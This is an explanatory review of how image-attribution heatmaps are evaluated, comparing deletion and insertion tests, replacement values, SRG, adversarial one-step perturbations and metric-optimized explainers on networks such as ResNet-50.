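| set to zero | 6, 2, 0 (area 2.50) | 6, 4, 0 (area 3.50) |
| darken by 1 | 6, 5, 3 (area 4.75) | 6, 4, 3 (area 4.25) |

Both rows use the same model and heatmaps. One heatmap correctly measures how much each pixel contributes compared with black, and the other correctly measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel.

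*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) extended this to linear models with any number of pixels. Its first proposition is that if deletion sets pixels to zero, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible deletion score, because they rank the pixels identically in a linear model. Its other proposition is that if deletion adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best.

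The proposition about noise has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 brightens a pixel by 0.5 on average, which raises the score wherever the weight is positive. In the example, following the plain gradient's order gives average scores of 6, 7 and 7.5, while the opposite order gives 6, 6.5 and 7.5, so the plain gradient gets the larger, worse area. The proposition holds if the noise is subtracted, so the best method does depend on the perturbation, as Picard and colleagues argue. But the proof doesn't explain their experiments with uniform noise, because there the noise replaced the pixels. In the two-pixel model, replacing the first pixel would lower the score by 3.5 points on average and replacing the second would lower it by 1, so gradient-times-input would win again.

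### Eleven replacement values on one network

For the experiments, Picard and colleagues made heatmaps for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with more than 15 methods, and computed deletion scores on over 2,000 photographs. They used 11 replacements:

- a single colour: zero, a random colour, the average or median colour of the data set, or the average colour of the photograph
- uniform or Gaussian noise
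- the photograph's own pixels, shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- the photograph with its wave patterns scrambled, in either strength or position

The methods' deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement, and it was equally unstable on a vision transformer. Anyone who wants a particular method to win could therefore look for a replacement that favours it.

Insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings on the ResNet-50, but only slightly more stable on the transformer. Picard and colleagues think the stability on the ResNet-50 is misleading. They measured how far each altered image was from the training data by comparing its activations with those of the nearest training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from a few steps at which the images were still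 fairly close to the training data. The exact percentage depends on the cutoff for counting an image as out-of-distribution, since the distance grows gradually.

Insertion starts from an image made entirely of the replacement value. Picard and colleagues suggest that the best-scoring heatmaps are those that produce images familiar to the network in the fewest steps, and that which heatmaps do so hardly depends on the replacement value. If so, the stable ranking is weak evidence of what the network relied on in the original photograph.

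### Removing information without making the image strange

A good replacement should remove the information in a region and leave the image familiar to the network. Picard and colleagues measured how much information each replacement removed by how far the network's raw class scores shrank. None of the standard replacements did both well, and those that removed more information made the images less familiar.

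A replacement can also be evidence for a class, as black patches were in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 images made entirely of one replacement, and for several of these images it predicted a class with high confidence.

Filling the gap with plausible scenery from an image generator may not solve the problem, as Picard and colleagues explain using the husky on snow. Suppose a network relies on the snow and a heatmap correctly ranks the snow first. The deletion test removes the snow, but the generator paints it back because the rest of the image shows a husky in a winter scene. The score barely falls, so the correct heatmap fails. If another heatmap wrongly ranks the dog first, the generator may replace the dog with more snow, which adds to the evidence the network uses. In another example, the generator reconstructed much the same content from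 a random mask and a structured one, so the two would get similar deletion scores. Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels, as ROAD does, could have a milder version of this problem, because the neighbours of a missing patch of snow are usually white.

Picard and colleagues conclude that a replacement should not depend on the photograph, but should depend on the network. They make one for each network with a form of feature visualization, but search for an image that brings all the activations just before the final layer as close to zero as possible:

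φ* = the φ that minimizes ‖*f*ₗ(*x*(φ))‖²

Here *x*(φ) is a picture built from wave patterns, and *f*ₗ(*x*) is the list of activations just before the final layer. Each pattern's strength stays at its average over the data set, which keeps the picture somewhat natural, and only the positions φ change. If the activations reach zero, the picture contributes nothing to the final scores. The resulting pictures looked very different across the nine networks tested.

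This replacement balanced removing information against staying familiar better than the standard ones did. That result counts for less because a picture that produces almost no activations is bound to do well on Picard and colleagues' measure of removal. They did not check whether using this replacement ranks heatmaps more correctly, for example on networks with planted features. They acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. A piece of the picture pasted over a dog's head may also be less neutral than the whole.

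### Subtracting one deletion order from the other

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) proposed a different remedy, which Picard and colleagues describe and test. They had also found that the rankings of six heatmap methods changed with the replacement. Their combined score, symmetric relevance gain, uses both deletion orders:

SRG = area when the least important pixels go first − area when the most important go first

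A good heatmap should get a large first area and a small second one. Subtracting the second from the first should also cancel some artefacts. If the cover lowers the average score by 0.2 in both orders, areas of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.6 and 0.1, and the difference is still 0.5. This works only if the artefacts lower the score equally in both orders, an assumption that Brocki and Chung had avoided.

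Blücher and colleagues got more consistent rankings with this score. But when Picard and colleagues computed it for 12 heatmap methods and ten replacements on a ResNet-50, the ranking depended on the replacement about as much as it did for deletion and insertion. They attribute the different results to Blücher and colleagues testing only replacements that remove relatively little information.

The two-pixel model suggests a more basic reason. When pixels go to zero, gradient-times-input has an SRG of 1 and the plain gradient has −1. When pixels darken by 1, the scores are −0.5 and 0.5, so the winner changes as it did before. Subtraction can cancel a disturbance that both orders share, but the disagreement remains because the two replacements measure different things.

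### Changing every pixel by one step

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, change every pixel value slightly instead of covering parts of the image. Each value moves up or down by one step out of 255, the smallest change an ordinary image file allows. They choose the direction with an adversarial attack, which uses the network's gradient to find the changes that most increase its error. They then restore the original values in the order given by the heatmap. If the heatmap is good, the score should recover early. They skip photographs on which the attack fails to change the network's answer.

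They compared this test with deletion and two kinds of insertion on 14 heatmap methods, using five convolutional networks on each of three image collections (ImageNet, pets and chest X-rays). They also included two dummy heatmaps that contain no information about the network, one random and one made by an edge detector. A sensible test should rank the random heatmap last and the edge detector second to last. The table shows how often this happened in the 15 combinations of network and collection. The last column gives the average Kendall's τ between the rankings for different combinations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no association.

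| Test | Random heatmap last | Edge detector second to last | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| deletion | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0.24 |
| insertion from black | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 0.35 |
| insertion from blur | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.43 |
| adversarial changes | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.47 |

On average, the deletion test scored the random heatmap slightly better (0.302) than Grad-CAM (0.310). The adversarial test passed every check with the dummies, although its rankings were only a little more consistent than those of insertion from blur. Its curves were also smoother, with the score rising or staying level at 97% of the steps, compared with about 65% for the other tests.

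SmoothGrad came first in the adversarial test and the plain gradient came second. Nieradzik and colleagues call SmoothGrad the best method currently available, but the test favours gradient methods for the same reason that darkening by 1 favours the plain gradient in the two-pixel model. Each pixel changes by only 1/255, so its effect on the network's error is roughly the size of its gradient times 1/255. A heatmap of gradient sizes therefore ranks the pixels almost exactly as the test does. In the test that inserts pixels into a blurred picture, the plain gradient had the worst average score of the 14 methods.

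Nieradzik and colleagues argue that the altered images stay close to the originals because their brightness and colours hardly change. A person would probably not notice the difference. But the attack is designed to make the network fail, and an image can be very close to a photograph in its pixels and still produce unusual activations. The test measures sensitivity to tiny changes well, but that sensitivity may have little to do with how the network responds when the dog's head is missing.

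### How well the tests agree

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 measures for evaluating heatmaps, six of them meant to assess faithfulness. They applied the measures to nine heatmap methods and three dummies: a random heatmap, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the picture. The study used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with another ResNet-50.

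No two faithfulness measures agreed significantly in all three settings. Two measures that correlate heatmap values with drops in the score agreed fairly well on ImageNet, with a Kendall's τ of 0.82 for ResNet-50 and 0.73 for VGG-16. Pixel flipping and a version of it that removes whole patches agreed significantly only on CIFAR-10.

Stassin and colleagues also varied the replacement among black, white and two kinds of random value. For pixel flipping, the τ between the method rankings from two replacements was sometimes below 0.2. If there are no ties, two rankings put a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs of methods in the same order, which is only 60% when τ is 0.2. For the patch version, τ was always above 0.85. But with a ResNet-50, both versions gave the random heatmap a good rank, so the patch version was not reliable even though its rankings changed little with the replacement.

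None of the six measures consistently ranked all three dummies near the bottom. One measure ranked the central blob best on one image collection and worst on the other. The blob is a debatable dummy, however, because photographers usually put the main object near the middle, so the blob can cover the right region in many photographs without using the network.

More recent heatmap methods also score worse than dummy heatmaps in some tests. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) evaluated 12 published methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With a ResNet-50, a random heatmap had a deletion score of 0.152, better than four of the 12 methods, including occlusion at 0.192. A heatmap of the centre had an insertion score of 0.576, better than two of the methods, but its deletion score was worse than the random heatmap's. Covering scattered pixels probably disrupts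 a picture more than covering a compact region, which improves a random heatmap's deletion score and worsens its insertion score.

### Heatmaps optimized for the test

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimized the insertion score directly, which should produce very faithful heatmaps if a high score means that a heatmap is faithful. For each photograph, they searched for masks that kept 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the picture and made the network's score for its original answer as high as possible. Each mask had to fit inside the next larger one. They averaged the five masks to get the heatmap.

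These heatmaps had by far the highest insertion scores, but they were fragmented and noisy. They also had the worst deletion scores in the comparison, apart from one tie. Starting from an all-black picture, the search could make convolutional networks predict 93–100% of the requested classes and a transformer predict 99.5%. Since a black picture contains no objects, the pattern of the mask must have supplied the evidence for the requested class.

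Zhang and McMillan then tested whether the high insertion scores depended on the same channels as the original prediction:

1. Run the network on the intact photograph and switch off channels in the last feature block, each time choosing the one whose loss lowers the score most.
2. Stop when the score has fallen below half its original value.
3. Repeat the insertion test with these channels off, and divide the new area by the old one.

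The resulting ratio, ρ, is the share of the insertion score that remains. It should be low if the inserted pixels work through the channels that supported the original prediction. Switching off the same number of random channels left about 99.5% of the score. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and includes the difference between the insertion and deletion scores.

| Heatmap | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion − deletion | ρ |
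|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.355 | 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.424 | 0.43 |
| optimized freely | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.642 | 0.82 |
| optimized with activations kept near the original | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.469 | 0.42 |

With the freely optimized heatmaps, the network reached its original answer largely through other channels. The fourth column shows the difference that Blücher and colleagues proposed, and these heatmaps rank first on it despite their poor deletion scores. Combining the two tests therefore does not prevent this kind of exploitation.

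For the last row, Zhang and McMillan blocked any step of the search that would push an activation further from its value for the intact photograph. This lost most of the extra insertion score, but the black-picture trick then worked for only about 0.1% of classes.

Their check also has limits, because switching channels off can put the network in an unnatural state and no value of ρ separates faithful heatmaps from unfaithful ones. On a vision transformer, a version of the check that removes image patches gave the freely optimized heatmaps 0.45, slightly lower than two established methods. One of the constrained searches on VGG-16 had an ordinary ρ of 0.42 but still succeeded with 95% of the black pictures. Zhang and McMillan demonstrated the exploit only for black, blurred and plain-coloured replacements, and suggest that ROAD's filling might limit it.

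Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *Learn to Rank* to make better heatmaps. They train a separate network, an explainer, to produce heatmaps with low deletion and high insertion scores for a given classifier. Ordinary sorting hinders this training because a small change in a heatmap value usually leaves the pixel order unchanged and occasionally swaps two pixels. They replace ordinary sorting with a soft version in which each region can belong partly to several ranks, so small changes always have some effect.

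An explainer could exploit artefacts of single pixels. To discourage this, the training method ranked whole regions on a grid whose size and position kept changing, and it penalized isolated peaks. The explainer was tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with a vision transformer, and the scores were averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Time per heatmap |
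|---|---|---|---|
| TIS, which drops sets of tokens | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.17 s |
| trained explainer | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.02 s |
| trained explainer, adjusted to each photograph | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.55 s |

TIS had the best scores among the earlier methods. The explainer came close to it without any adjustment, and overtook it on both deletion and insertion after three rounds of optimization on the photograph being explained. It is also fast, which is a clear practical advantage. But the explainer was trained on deletion and insertion, so its lead on them is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same lead would be for a method that wasn't. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores are only proxies and depend on the replacement. They also report gains on ROAD and on a test that compares heatmaps with object outlines, but ROAD is also a deletion test, and an object's outline may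 not match what the classifier relies on.

An explainer that has to work for many photographs is less able to fit a misleading pattern to one of them than a search on a single photograph. The three extra rounds restore some of that ability. Running the black-picture test on the explainer before and after those rounds would show whether this matters.

### Steps that remove all the evidence at once

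In very large images, the size of each deletion step can matter as much as the replacement value. Danese and colleagues study pathology slides and industrial photographs in which the relevant evidence may occupy less than 0.01% of the image. On ordinary 224 × 224-pixel photographs, they delete 1% of the pixels, or 502, at each step. In an 8,192 × 8,192-pixel image, a 1% step would delete about 671,000 pixels, while evidence occupying 0.01% of the image would cover only about 6,700.

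Suppose all the evidence for "tumour" is in such a square. One heatmap ranks the square first, and another ranks 600,000 irrelevant pixels ahead of it. With either heatmap, the deletion test removes the whole square in its first step, so the test cannot tell them apart, although the first is far more useful to a pathologist.

Danese and colleagues therefore space the steps logarithmically. If the steps fall at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the pixels, a heatmap that ranks the tumour first makes the score drop at 0.01%, while one that puts 50,000 irrelevant pixels ahead of it makes the score drop only at 1%. The interval from 0.001% to 0.01% counts as much as the interval from 1% to 10%, so the choice of smallest step also affects the result. Starting at 0.1% would hide the difference between the two heatmaps.
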